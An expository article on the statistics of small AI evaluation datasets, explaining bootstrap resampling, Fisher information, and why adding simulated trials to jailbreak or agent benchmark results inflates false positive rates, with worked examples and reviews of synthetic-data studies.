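# Resampling small AI evaluation datasets and the validity of simulated trials

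## Small evaluation datasets and three uses of simulation

Developers, government institutes and academic groups evaluate an AI system by running it on a set of prompts or tasks and recording what it does. In a jailbreak test, the prompts ask for something the system should refuse, and each run ends in either a refusal or the harmful output. In an audit of an agent (a system that uses tools over many steps), the outcome may be whether the agent finished a task or broke a rule. The dataset often holds a few dozen outcomes, which leaves considerable doubt about how the system behaves in general.

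Simulation can generate thousands more outcomes that resemble those, in very little computing time. Statisticians have done this since the 1970s, for good reasons. How the evaluator uses the simulated outcomes determines whether they help with a small evaluation or whether new runs are needed.

### Why the datasets are small

Evaluation datasets are small partly because they need expert labour. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, observe that specialised benchmarks tend to hold tens to hundreds of examples per task because good labels are expensive. Their examples include CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students annotated and attorneys reviewed at an estimated cost of $2 million, or nearly $4,000 per contract. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, which by Bowyer and colleagues' count has around 300 problems in 23 categories,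 some with fewer than three problems. Jailbreak tests also need someone to judge whether each response was harmful. Such expert judgement is expensive and hard to scale, according to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), and most researchers use an automated classifier instead.

Agents are expensive to run even when scoring is automatic. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports costs collected in June 2026 for a single pass over several software benchmarks. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, depending on which of three frontier models ran them, and the most expensive pass over a related benchmark with 517 tasks cost $2,270. A team tuning an agent may repeat such a pass dozens of times. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a total cost of about $46,000 for 242 agent runs on a public leaderboard.

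An evaluation may also have few distinct scenarios to test. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, but many repeat one another. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight jailbreak methods on 50 of the prompts, a subset that earlier researchers had adopted to remove duplicates and near-duplicates.

Jailbreak datasets usually contain 100 to 500 prompts, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). HarmBench has 400, StrongREJECT 313, and JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct 100 each. A few collections are much larger, though their size can also be misleading. One has 1,920 prompts but includes runs of 20 that differ only in a word or two. Researchers often test on a fraction of a dataset to save computing, and Beyer and colleagues found published evaluations that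 used 159, 100, 50 and even 40 prompts.

Beyer and colleagues illustrate the noise with a hypothetical model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the estimated success rate is 50%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. They expect the real uncertainty to be larger, because deployed models answer with some randomness and real users do not draw their prompts from a benchmark. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

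Beyer and colleagues acknowledge the case for small datasets. One common automated attack needs 256,000 evaluations of the network for every prompt, so many university groups cannot run it on large datasets. A small dataset is also enough when the effect is large, and 50 prompts were enough to show that attacks adapted to a particular model could succeed almost every time. But small datasets are a problem when differences are moderate, as they are in most comparisons between systems.

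### Basic terms and a running example

A trial is one run of the system under test that yields one recorded outcome. An item is one prompt, task or scenario, on which the evaluator may run one or more trials. For example, Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work at the command line, has 89 items with five trials each, for a total of 445 trials per agent.

The attack success rate is the share of either trials or items on which the system produced the harmful output, and anyone reporting it needs to state which. Nguyen and colleagues describe a common version that counts an item as a success if any of several attempts succeeded. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, the same system has an expected rate of 1% with one attempt per item and about 60% with 90 attempts.

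In a hypothetical evaluation, an evaluator gives system A 20 harmful prompts, one trial each, and records 9 jailbreaks. The evaluator then gives system B 20 different prompts of the same kind, also one trial each, and records 4 jailbreaks. The attack success rates are 45% for A and 20% for B.

A's observed rate is higher than B's in these 40 trials. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this a descriptive statement and distinguish it from an inferential claim, which is about the probability of success over all the prompts and runs that the 20 are meant to represent. The observed rate is only an estimate of that probability. Determining which system is safer requires the inferential claim. It also requires that the judge scored the responses correctly, which no calculation on the recorded outcomes can establish.

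Statisticians usually test the inferential claim against a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no difference. Here, the null hypothesis is that A and B have the same underlying probability of producing the harmful output. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

Fisher's exact test computes it by counting. The 40 trials contain 13 jailbreaks in all. If the two systems are equally vulnerable and the trials independent, every way of placing 13 jailbreaks among 40 trials is equally likely, so the probability that exactly *k* of them fall to system A is

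C(20, *k*) × C(20, 13 − *k*) / C(40, 13),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Adding this up for nine or more gives 8.8%. A split of the same size in B's disfavour would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles the figure, and p is about 0.18.

So two equally vulnerable systems would produce a gap at least this wide, in one direction or the other, in roughly 18 experiments out of 100. This does not mean that there is an 18% chance that A and B are equally vulnerable, because the calculation assumes that they are. Nor does a p-value of 0.18 show that the systems are alike. With only 20 trials on each system, a p-value like this would be common even if A were twice as vulnerable as B.

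By convention, researchers report a difference when p falls below a threshold, usually 0.05. The threshold is meant to cap the false positive rate, which is how often a test reports a difference when none exists. Power is how often the test detects a difference of a given size when it does exist. If the true rates were exactly 45% and 20%, Fisher's test on 20 trials per system would give p below 0.05 only about 29% of the time. This is partly because of the test itself, which Bowyer and colleagues describe as overly conservative when trials are few. It keeps the false positive rate below the threshold but has less power as a result. With system B at 4 jailbreaks in 20 trials, system A would have needed 11 for the difference to be significant.

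A confidence interval is often more informative than a p-value. It is a range computed by a method that should contain the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. The share that the method actually achieves is called its coverage. For system A, the Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples, runs from 26% to 66%. For the difference between the systems (B minus A), a related method gives a range from −4 to +49 percentage points, so the data are compatible with B being anything from slightly worse than A to much better.

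Real comparisons can have the same problem even with far more trials when the gap is small. Beyer and colleagues reanalyzed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 harmless prompts that a model might wrongly refuse. Reading the counts off a chart, they estimated that o1 answered 232 properly and Claude 222. A standard test gave p of about 0.12, so the results on that dataset alone were too weak to support the claim of an improvement.

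### How the bootstrap works

Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced the best-known way of simulating from observed data. He wanted to know how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample when one has a single sample and knows nothing else about the population. For system A's 20 outcomes, the procedure works as follows.

1. Write the outcomes down as nine ones and eleven zeros, and give each of the 20 the same chance, 1/20, of coming up in a draw.
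2. Draw 20 times, putting the outcome back after every draw. Some of the original trials will turn up twice or more and others not at all, so the new sample may contain seven jailbreaks, or twelve. (Without putting them back, one would get the same nine every time.)
3. Compute the attack success rate in the new sample, store it, and repeat the drawing some thousands of times.

The stored rates centre on 45%, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the middle 95% lie between 25% and 65%. The method relies on the resampled rates varying around the observed rate roughly as rates from real samples vary around the true rate. But resampling cannot reveal the true rate. If it is 30% and the evaluator happened to draw an unlucky set of prompts, the simulated rates will still centre on 45%.

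For yes-or-no outcomes, a familiar formula gives the standard deviation without a computer, here √(0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.11, which is why Efron used them as his simplest example. Drawing random samples becomes useful for quantities without a convenient formula, such as a median. To compare A and B, the evaluator resamples their outcomes separately and takes the difference each time. In this example, the differences have a standard deviation of about 14 points around the observed gap of 25.

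In one of Efron's experiments, drawing more bootstrap samples would barely have improved the estimates. He generated 200 artificial datasets of 13 observations each and drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset to estimate the typical error of the median. The true value of that error was 0.95. The estimates averaged about 1.00, but they varied across datasets with a standard deviation of 0.32. Efron calculated that infinitely many bootstrap samples would have reduced this standard deviation only to 0.31. The difference of 0.01 is due to Monte Carlo error, which comes from using a finite number of simulated draws, and the remaining variation is due to having only 13 observations per dataset.

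### Description, planning and augmentation

The same few lines of code can serve three purposes, and much of the confusion about simulated trials comes from running them together.

The bootstrap as Efron proposed it describes the uncertainty of the data at hand. Each simulated sample has 20 trials because the real one had 20, and the evaluator still reports 9 of 20, with a measure of its precision. This use is legitimate if the resampling respects the structure of the data and the sample is large enough to resemble its population. If the 20 outcomes had come from four prompts with five trials each, resampling them as 20 independent trials would generally understate the uncertainty. Bootstrap intervals from very few trials also tend to be too narrow. If none of the 20 trials had produced a jailbreak, no bootstrap sample would contain one, and the interval would shrink to a single point at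 zero.

Simulation can also help plan an experiment. The evaluator assumes true rates, such as 45% and 20%, generates outcomes for 50 trials per system, applies Fisher's test, and repeats this many times to see how often p falls below 0.05. Repeating the exercise with 100 or 200 trials shows how much power the extra trials would add. A related method replays recorded outcomes. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) examines how many tasks from completed benchmark runs an evaluator would have needed to choose between two systems. No single fraction works everywhere, and a partial run can save money but cover the wrong groups of tasks. Planning from assumed rates has a different weakness, because the rates usually come from the small dataset itself. If A's true rate is 35% and B's is 28%, both well inside their intervals, an evaluator who plans for 45% and 20% will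 run far too few trials.

The dispute is about augmentation, which means adding simulated trials to the dataset as if someone had run them. An evaluator might draw 180 more outcomes for each system from its observed rate, add them to the original 20, and run the test on 200 trials per system. Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, acknowledge the appeal of a method that promises realistic data at a fraction of the usual price. They also accept the bootstrap, which they count as a form of synthetic data, as a well-understood tool for estimation and testing. But they object to treating synthetic data as a larger sample. All the information is in the real trials, so drawing more from the bootstrap cannot make an estimate more precise, and a test that counts simulated trials as real will produce false positives.

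Dale and colleagues do not reject all augmentation. Someone training an image classifier may add rotated copies of the pictures because she knows that a rotated object is still the same object, and training on the copies adds that knowledge to the model. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) makes a compatible argument that any benefit from simulated physical data must come from bias, meaning that the generator smooths the real data or pulls an estimate towards a more plausible value. This can reduce error if the assumption behind it is sound. The 180 extra outcomes for system A add no such assumption. They are generated from the observed rate of 45%, so on average they leave the estimate unchanged and only inflate the number of trials used in the test.

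## Mathematical results on what simulated trials can add

Dale and colleagues base their objection to the 180 extra outcomes on a theorem. They prove that data generated only from the observed sample carry no information about the system beyond what the sample already held. The proof covers every method of generating such data, from the bootstrap to a neural network trained only on the 20 outcomes.

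### Zero Fisher information

Fisher information measures how sharply data distinguish one value of an unknown quantity from nearby values. In the running example, let θ be the probability that system A produces the harmful output on a prompt of the kind tested. The likelihood is the probability of the observed outcomes, seen as a function of θ. For 9 jailbreaks and 11 refusals, it is

θ⁹ × (1 − θ)¹¹.

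The logarithm of this curve peaks at θ = 0.45. The sharper the peak, the worse nearby values of θ fit the data, and the more precisely the data determine θ. Fisher information is the curvature of the log-likelihood at the true θ, averaged over the datasets the system might have produced. For *n* independent yes-or-no trials it equals *n* / (θ(1 − θ)), so it is proportional to the number of trials. Its reciprocal is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate of θ can have. With 20 trials and θ = 0.45, the information is about 81, so the smallest standard error is √(1/81), or about 0.11, the same 11 percentage points that the bootstrap gave.

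Now the evaluator adds simulated outcomes. The proof has four steps.

1. The probability of obtaining both the real and the simulated outcomes is the probability of the real ones, multiplied by the probability of the simulated ones given the real ones.
2. Only the probability of the real outcomes depends on θ. Once those 20 outcomes are fixed, the computer draws from them in the same way whatever θ is.
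3. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the simulated outcomes add the same constant to the log-likelihood at every value of θ.
4. A constant has no slope and no curvature. The log-likelihood keeps its peak and its shape, and the Fisher information in the real and simulated outcomes together equals the information in the real ones alone.

The bootstrap is the simplest case. Each draw picks one of the *n* observed trials with probability 1/*n*, so any particular series of *k* draws has probability (1/*n*)^*k*. The logarithm of this probability is −*k* log *n*, which does not depend on θ. For example, 180 draws from 20 trials lower the log-likelihood by about 539 at every value of θ.

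Augmentation goes wrong at the second step. Running a standard test on 90 jailbreaks and 110 refusals uses the likelihood θ⁹⁰ × (1 − θ)¹¹⁰, which treats every simulated jailbreak as if the system had produced it with probability θ, when the computer actually produced it with probability 9/20. This mistake multiplies the apparent information by ten and cuts the apparent standard deviation from 11 percentage points to 3.5.

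A related theorem covers someone who receives only the simulated data. Dale and colleagues show that such data cannot contain more Fisher information about θ than the original sample did, so a million outcomes simulated from 20 trials are at most as informative as those 20 trials. The simulated outcomes may be much less informative, and a generator that ignores the sample and always draws from the same fixed distribution produces data with no information about θ. The recipient also needs to know how the generator used the original data and how many real trials there were, or the standard errors are liable to be too small.

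Dale and colleagues also give a Bayesian version, which reaches the same conclusion. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each value of θ is before the experiment, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. If every value of θ is equally plausible beforehand, 9 jailbreaks in 20 trials give a posterior with a mean of 45.5% and a standard deviation of about 10 points. Updating on the simulated outcomes multiplies this posterior by their probability given the real outcomes. That probability is the same for all θ, so it cancels and the posterior does not change. If the evaluator instead treats the 180 simulated draws as real, the standard deviation falls to about 3.5 points. With more draws, it would approach zero, and the posterior would concentrate around whatever rate the generator used.

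An evaluator also could not discover by trial and error whether the extra outcomes had helped. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) contrast estimation with machine learning, where a developer who adds synthetic examples to a training set can check on held-out data whether the model improved. Someone estimating an attack success rate cannot make a similar check, because it would require knowing the true rate they are trying to estimate.

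### Why simulation cannot raise the power of the best test

Fisher information is about the precision of estimates. A separate argument shows that simulated trials cannot help any test detect a difference between two systems if the generator uses only the observed data, however the real and simulated outcomes are combined.

A procedure that starts from the real outcomes *x*, simulates more and tests for a difference between two systems can reach different conclusions on the same *x*, because the simulated outcomes vary. So for a given *x*, it reports a difference with some probability φ(*x*). This probability depends on the generator and the test, but the systems' true rates affect it only through *x*. The evaluator could therefore skip the simulation, calculate φ(*x*), and report a difference at random with that probability. This would give exactly the same false positive rate and power,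 whatever the true rates are.

Statisticians call the coin-tossing version a randomised test, and the standard theory includes such tests among the candidates for the best test. *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (2026) defines the trade-off function for two hypotheses as the lowest rate of missed differences that any test, randomised or not, can achieve at each false positive rate. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) defines the same optimum using a rejection rule that can take any value between 0 and 1. A procedure that simulates extra trials is one of these tests, so it can match the best test on the original data but cannot beat it.

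*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) states the general form as a lemma: processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The lemma matters for privacy because nobody should be able to learn more about an individual merely by processing a published result. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) gives the version for decisions, in which adding noise to an experiment cannot lower the Bayes risk, the smallest average loss the decision-maker can achieve. The limit therefore also applies to decisions made without a significance test, such as which of two systems to deploy.

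The argument applies only to the best test, and evaluators often use others, such as Fisher's exact test. With 13 jailbreaks in 40 trials, Fisher's test is significant at the 5% level only if the jailbreaks split 10 to 3 or more unevenly between the two systems. Equally vulnerable systems produce such a split about 4.1% of the time, so the false positive rate is 0.9 percentage points below the permitted 5%. A randomised version of the test would also count about 7% of 9-to-4 splits as significant, which brings the rate to exactly 5% and slightly raises the power. Simulated trials could supply the randomness, but so could coin flips, and few evaluators would want to decide that way whether one system is safer than another.

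### The running example with ten times the trials

Suppose that the evaluator adds the 180 simulated outcomes per system anyway. On average, this gives 90 jailbreaks in 200 trials for system A and 40 in 200 for system B. A common way to compare two rates is the z-test, which divides the difference by its standard error, the standard deviation that the difference would have if the systems were equally vulnerable. The overall jailbreak rate is 32.5% before and after the enlargement, so the two calculations differ only in the number of trials:

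20 trials per system: *z* = 0.25 / √(2 × 0.325 × 0.675 / 20) = 1.69

200 trials per system: *z* = 0.25 / √(2 × 0.325 × 0.675 / 200) = 5.34

A result is significant at the 5% level if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The original data give p of about 0.09. This is lower than the 0.18 from Fisher's test because the z-test is an approximation and less conservative. The enlarged data give p of about one in ten million. *z* grew by a factor of √10 only because the evaluator put 200 in the formula instead of 20.

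To see how often this misleads, write σ² for the variance of a single outcome, *n* for the number of real trials per system and *m* for the number of simulated ones. Take first an evaluator who tests the simulated trials alone. Two sources of error affect the simulated rate for one system:

- The observed rate differs from the true rate by chance, with variance σ²/*n*.
- The simulated rate differs from the observed rate by chance, with variance of about σ²/*m*.

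The total variance is σ²(1/*n* + 1/*m*). The test's formula includes only σ²/*m* because it assumes the *m* simulated trials are independent runs of the system. The true variance is therefore about 1 + *m*/*n* times the assumed one. Comparing two systems doubles both variances, so their ratio stays the same.

If the systems are equally vulnerable, *z* should have a standard deviation of 1, but it now has one of √(1 + *m*/*n*). It therefore falls outside ±1.96 as often as a correct *z* would fall outside ±1.96 / √(1 + *m*/*n*). For *m* = *n*, those limits are ±1.39, and a correct *z* falls outside them about 17% of the time.

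Appending the simulated trials to the real ones gives a combined rate with variance σ²/*n* + *m*σ²/(*n* + *m*)². The test assumes σ²/(*n* + *m*), so the true variance is 1 + *m*/*n* + *m*/(*n* + *m*) times the assumed one. The table gives false positive rates for a nominal 5% test when the real samples are reasonably large.

| Simulated trials per system | Variance ratio, simulated trials only | False positive rate, simulated trials only | Variance ratio, real and simulated together | False positive rate, real and simulated together |
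|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = *n* | 2 | 17% | 2.5 | 22% |
| *m* = 10*n* | 11 | 55% | 11.9 | 57% |
| *m* = 100*n* | 101 | 85% | 102 | 85% |

When *m* = *n*, keeping the real trials makes the error rate worse, even though the combined estimate is more precise than one from simulated trials alone. The test uses a sample size of 2*n* instead of *n*, and this overstatement outweighs the gain in precision. With enough simulated trials, the evaluator will report a difference between two identical systems almost every time.

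Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, derive the same variance for a broad class of estimates and check it on real records in one of their experiments. They repeatedly drew samples of *n* = 5,000 people from a census dataset and generated *m* = 5,000 synthetic people from each sample, using bootstrapping to produce the ages. Standard 95% intervals for the average age, computed from the synthetic people alone, contained the true value 83.5% of the time, close to the 83% that the formula predicts. Multiplying the standard error by √(1 + *m*/*n*), a correction that Raab and colleagues had proposed in 2016, brought coverage to 95%. This minimal correction fails badly for synthetic data from deep generative models.

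The correction also removes the apparent discovery in the running example. If all 200 trials per system are simulated from 20 real ones, then *m*/*n* is 10 and the variance ratio is 11. Dividing 5.34 by √11 gives a corrected *z* of 1.61. If 20 of the 200 are real and 180 simulated, the ratio is 10.9 and the corrected *z* is 1.62. Both values are slightly below the original 1.69 because the simulation added some noise.

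Giving the simulated trials some weight, but less than the real ones, still makes the estimate less precise. If the simulated rate gets weight *w* and the real rate 1 − *w*, the variance of the combination is σ²/*n* + *w*²σ²/*m*, which is smallest when *w* is zero. Simulating more trials raises *m* and shrinks the second term, but the variance cannot fall below σ²/*n*. The same limit appears in *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression* (2025), which tests a valid method for analysing synthetic records. With 200 synthetic records, the standard errors were larger than those from the original data, and with 5,000 they were nearly the same.

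### Sample amplification

The strongest opposing result comes from *Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2019), which proved that an algorithm can sometimes turn a dataset into a larger one that passes for genuine, even when the original is far too small to learn its distribution from.

Amplification can be described as a game between two players. The amplifier receives *n* independent draws from an unknown distribution and must produce a larger set. The verifier knows the true distribution and has unlimited computing power, but doesn't see the original draws. A verifier must accept a set of the larger size drawn independently from the true distribution with probability at least 3/4. The amplifier succeeds if every such verifier accepts the amplifier's set with probability at least 2/3.

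The amplifier can win, for example, when 1,000 prompts are drawn at random, with replacement, from an unknown list of 10,000. The birthday paradox implies that about 50 prompts will appear twice, give or take about 7. The amplifier can copy a few of the prompts that appeared once, add the copies and shuffle the set. The slightly larger set still has a plausible number of repeats, so the verifier has no good reason to reject it, but the copies add no information about the other prompts on the list.

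For distributions over at most *k* distinct values, Axelrod and colleagues show that a method can add a number of draws proportional to *n*/√*k* to an original *n*, and that no method can do better except in the constant. One extra draw becomes possible once *n* is around √*k*, whereas learning the distribution takes a number of draws proportional to *k*. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) data in *d* dimensions with an unknown mean and known spread, the number of extra points is proportional to *n*/√*d*. The optimal method for Gaussian data shifts the original points to conceal that the new ones were generated around their average, so it does not preserve the experiment's original data. Methods that leave the original points unchanged cannot add one point until *n* reaches roughly *d*/log *d*.

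Axelrod, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *On the Statistical Complexity of Sample Amplification*, extended the theory to many more distributions. They proved that for essentially all distributions made up of *d* independent components, the number of extra samples cannot exceed a constant times *n*/√*d*. For Gaussian data whose spread is also unknown, the limit falls to a constant times *n*/*d*.

Recorded jailbreaks and refusals are much simpler than any of these, because they are flips of a coin with an unknown bias, a case the 2019 paper covers directly. The amplifier can add a small fixed fraction of *n* by flipping a coin with the observed bias and shuffling the results in, but it cannot go beyond some constant multiple of *n*. If it could, averaging the enlarged set would estimate the bias more accurately than *n* flips allow. A tenfold enlargement fails even against a simple verifier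 who knows the true rate and rejects any set that differs from it significantly at the 5% level. This verifier would accept 95% of genuine sets but, given the variance ratio of 10.9, only about 45% of sets with nine simulated trials for every real one, well short of two in three.

Amplification is consistent with the power argument because it is possible only where genuine extra trials would have added little. An amplified set is nearly indistinguishable from a set with genuine extra trials, so a test should perform nearly as well on it. But no processing of the original *n* trials can beat the best test on them, so the genuine extra trials could have increased power only slightly.

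The 2022 paper shows that the amplification problem is equivalent to computing Le Cam's distance between *n* draws and the larger number. Le Cam's distance measures how much worse off a decision maker could be with one experiment than with another, over all decisions with losses between 0 and 1. If the distance is at most ε, any test on the larger real dataset has a counterpart on the original *n* draws whose false positive rate is at most ε higher and whose power is at most ε lower. The theorem therefore limits how much the additional real trials could have helped, and it gives no reason to think that simulated trials would help more.

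A larger tolerance ε also allows more false positives. The 2019 definition is equivalent, up to the choice of constant, to letting the probability of any event differ by up to one third between amplified and genuine sets. A test at the 5% level could then have a false positive rate as high as 38% on amplified data that meet the definition. With the tolerance of 0.1 that the 2022 paper suggests, the rate could still reach 15%. These are worst cases, and adding two simulated trials to every 20 real ones would raise the rate only to about 7% by the formula above. But even then, the simulated trials add false positives without any benefit to the evaluator.

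The verifier in the game also cannot see the original data, which an evaluator can. Axelrod and colleagues stress that if the verifier could see it, amplification would become as hard as learning the distribution. An evaluator who simulates trials knows which ones are real, as would a reader who had the full record. The amplified set can therefore pass as genuine only with people who have not been told how it was made.

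Amplification can still help an analysis that was not using the data well. The 2019 paper gives a regression example in which the analyst estimates how much of the variation in an outcome a linear model leaves unexplained. The usual unbiased estimate divides the sum of squared errors by *n* − *d*, where *d* is the number of predictors, and it is very noisy when *n* is only slightly larger than *d*. In a simulation, Axelrod and colleagues reduced the estimate's average squared error by adding two artificial points generated from the fitted model.

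The improvement comes from a larger divisor. Each artificial point has noise with only 5/*n* times the estimated variance, so for a large dataset it lies almost on the fitted line. The two points barely change the sum of squared errors, but they raise the divisor to *n* − *d* + 2. An analyst could use this divisor directly, and it is known to give the lowest average squared error of any divisor when the noise is Gaussian. The simulated points therefore corrected a weakness in the estimator indirectly. Axelrod and colleagues say that amplification adds no new information to the original data, though it may make the existing information easier for a limited algorithm to use.

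### What the theorems leave open

An evaluator who has been using a poor method can still learn more from the same trials, for example by replacing an overly cautious test. If both systems answered the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt often detects smaller differences than comparing their overall rates. Simulation may help carry out the better analysis, but it does not add to the 20 trials.

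Outside knowledge can also improve an estimate. Dale and colleagues give the example of a coin whose record omits every second head. Suppose, similarly, that a fault in the logging software lost every second jailbreak of system A. The 9 recorded jailbreaks would then imply about 18 actual ones, and adding 9 artificial ones would move the estimate from 45% to about 62%. The artificial outcomes improve the estimate because the evaluator knows about the fault. The evaluator could instead include that knowledge in the likelihood or the prior. The 9 additions still do not count as independent trials when the evaluator computes the standard error.

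The theorems also do not apply to a generator that has learned from other data, such as earlier evaluations of similar systems. Its output may contain information that the 20 trials lack, along with any bias in those other data. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) tests a method for this situation. The method had more power than using the real data alone when the synthetic data were good, and its false positive rate stays within a stated margin of the nominal level when the synthetic data are misleading. Kulynych and colleagues caution that a valid method of combining real and synthetic data does not guarantee a better estimate, because the gain depends on how well the synthetic data match the system under test.

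## Simulation experiments in which synthetic records are counted as data

The false positive rates calculated so far come from a formula for large samples and simple generators. Simulation experiments measure the error rate directly, even for generators too complicated for a formula. The experimenter chooses the truth and so can count how often an analysis gets it wrong. For the running example, the experiment would have five steps.

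1. Set the truth. Both systems have a 32.5% probability of producing the harmful output, so there is no difference to find.
2. Draw 20 trials for each system from that probability.
3. Fit a generator to each system's 20 outcomes and generate 180 more.
4. Test for a difference as if all 200 outcomes per system were real, and note whether p is below 0.05.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The share of repetitions with p below 0.05 is the false positive rate.

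The variance formula predicts a rate of about 55% here. The experimenter could measure power by giving the two systems different probabilities in step 1, and coverage by computing an interval in step 4 and counting how often it contains the true value.

The measured rate has Monte Carlo error. With 200 repetitions, a test with a true false positive rate of 5% will usually have a measured rate between 2% and 8%. More repetitions reduce this error, but the result still holds only for the conditions that the experimenter chose to simulate. If real prompts come in clusters of near-duplicates and the simulated ones are independent, the experiment will miss the errors that clustering causes. Such an experiment can show that a method fails even under favourable conditions, but not that a particular real dataset resembles the conditions under which a method worked.

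### Simple and deep generators

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Decruyenaere and colleagues. They invented a disease and specified how five patient variables arise (age, disease stage, biomarker level, therapy and death). They drew 200 samples at each of five sizes (50, 160, 500, 1,600 and 5,000 patients), trained every generator on every sample, and generated as many synthetic patients as the sample contained. They then computed 17 quantities, including averages, proportions and regression coefficients, from the synthetic patients alone and compared them with the known true values.

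Decruyenaere and colleagues tested statistical generators and deep generative models. The statistical generators were Synthpop, which fits a regression for each variable given the earlier ones and draws new values from it, and two Bayesian networks, which estimate tables of probabilities for each variable given the variables it depends on. One network was given the true dependencies, and the other had to learn them. The deep generative models were CTGAN, in which one neural network produces records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and TVAE, which learns to compress records and reconstruct them. The researchers ran each deep model with default settings and with settings they had tuned.

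The table shows the results for average age. The second and third columns show how much the ordinary standard error, computed as if the synthetic patients were real, understated the actual spread of the estimates. The last two columns convert the figures for 5,000 patients into approximate false positive rates for a nominal 5% test, ignoring any bias in the estimates. The correction is the factor √(1 + *m*/*n*) from the previous section, which equals √2 here.

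| Generator | Standard error too small by, 50 patients | Standard error too small by, 5,000 patients | Implied false positive rate, uncorrected | Implied false positive rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthpop | 40% | 27% | 15% | 4% |
| Bayesian network, learned structure | 28% | 31% | 18% | 6% |
| CTGAN, tuned | 46% | 79% | 68% | 56% |
| CTGAN, default | 66% | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| TVAE, tuned | 41% | 79% | 67% | 55% |
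| TVAE, default | 66% | 86% | 78% | 69% |

For the two statistical generators in the table, the uncorrected rates are close to the 17% that the variance formula predicts. The network with the true structure was an exception, since its uncorrected standard error for average age was only 2% too small at 5,000 patients. Decruyenaere and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran the significance tests themselves. Uncorrected tests had false positive rates above 5%, and the correction brought them to about 5% for the statistical generators but not for the deep ones. The correction also reduced power, most of all in small samples, because a valid standard error must include the uncertainty the generator added.

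### Why the correction fails for deep generative models

The deep generators did worse with more data. Tuned CTGAN's standard error was about half the correct size with 50 patients and about a fifth with 5,000.

The usual standard error and the correction are both based on the assumption that the error of an estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Decruyenaere and colleagues checked this by fitting a curve *n*^−*a* to the errors at the five sample sizes. For average age, they estimated *a* at 0.49 in the original data and 0.53 with Synthpop, close to the expected 0.5, but at 0.22 with TVAE and 0.03 with default CTGAN. With an exponent of 0.03, having 100 times as many patients reduces the actual error by only 13%, while the reported standard error still becomes ten times smaller. The exponents are imprecise because each was fitted to only five points (the 95% interval for default CTGAN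 runs from −0.34 to 0.41), but most of those for deep generators were well below 0.5.

Multiplying the standard error by a fixed factor cannot correct it at every sample size, because the factor needed grows with the sample. At 5,000 patients, the standard error from default CTGAN was about 22 times too small, and the correction multiplies it by only 1.4. Generating more synthetic patients does not help either, because the excess error comes from the trained model.

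Decruyenaere and colleagues attribute the slow convergence to regularisation, which stops a neural network from memorising its training data. Developers tune it so that the synthetic records as a whole resemble the real ones. The best setting for overall resemblance can be a poor one for estimating the average age or the effect of a therapy, and the resulting error may shrink slowly.

Synthetic records can score high on similarity and still lose a relation between variables. At 5,000 patients, tuned CTGAN scored 0.988 out of 1 on a common similarity measure, against 0.996 for Synthpop, but the relation between age and death was 98% weaker in its synthetic patients than in the truth. The measure compares variables one at a time, so it cannot detect this loss. An analyst using these records would probably have missed a real effect. The statistical generators also produced biased estimates when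 their assumptions were wrong. For example, the Bayesian network with the true structure sorted age into categories and understated the effect of age on death by 58%.

Default CTGAN also failed in the census experiment, so the failure was not limited to the invented disease with five variables, which may be unrepresentative. The full census dataset of 45,222 people supplied the true values. CTGAN's 95% intervals for average age contained the true value 12% of the time before the correction and 13% after it. For the effect of age on income, coverage rose from 59% to 77%. With Synthpop, the correction worked for average age, but it raised coverage for the effect of age on income only from 70.5% to 87%.

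The rows for statistical generators are the relevant ones for bare jailbreak counts, because a generator of yes-or-no outcomes has only one rate to estimate. The rows for deep generators matter more to an evaluator who simulates whole records, for instance by asking a language model to write more transcripts. Decruyenaere and colleagues did not test language models, but they expected the same problem, since developers tune all such models to a general criterion rather than to the quantity a later analyst wants to estimate.

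### Repairs that use the original data

Later work restored the normal rate of convergence for at least some analyses. *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression* deals with generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, the standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to other variables. An evaluator might use logistic regression to estimate how the probability of a jailbreak changes with the length of the prompt.

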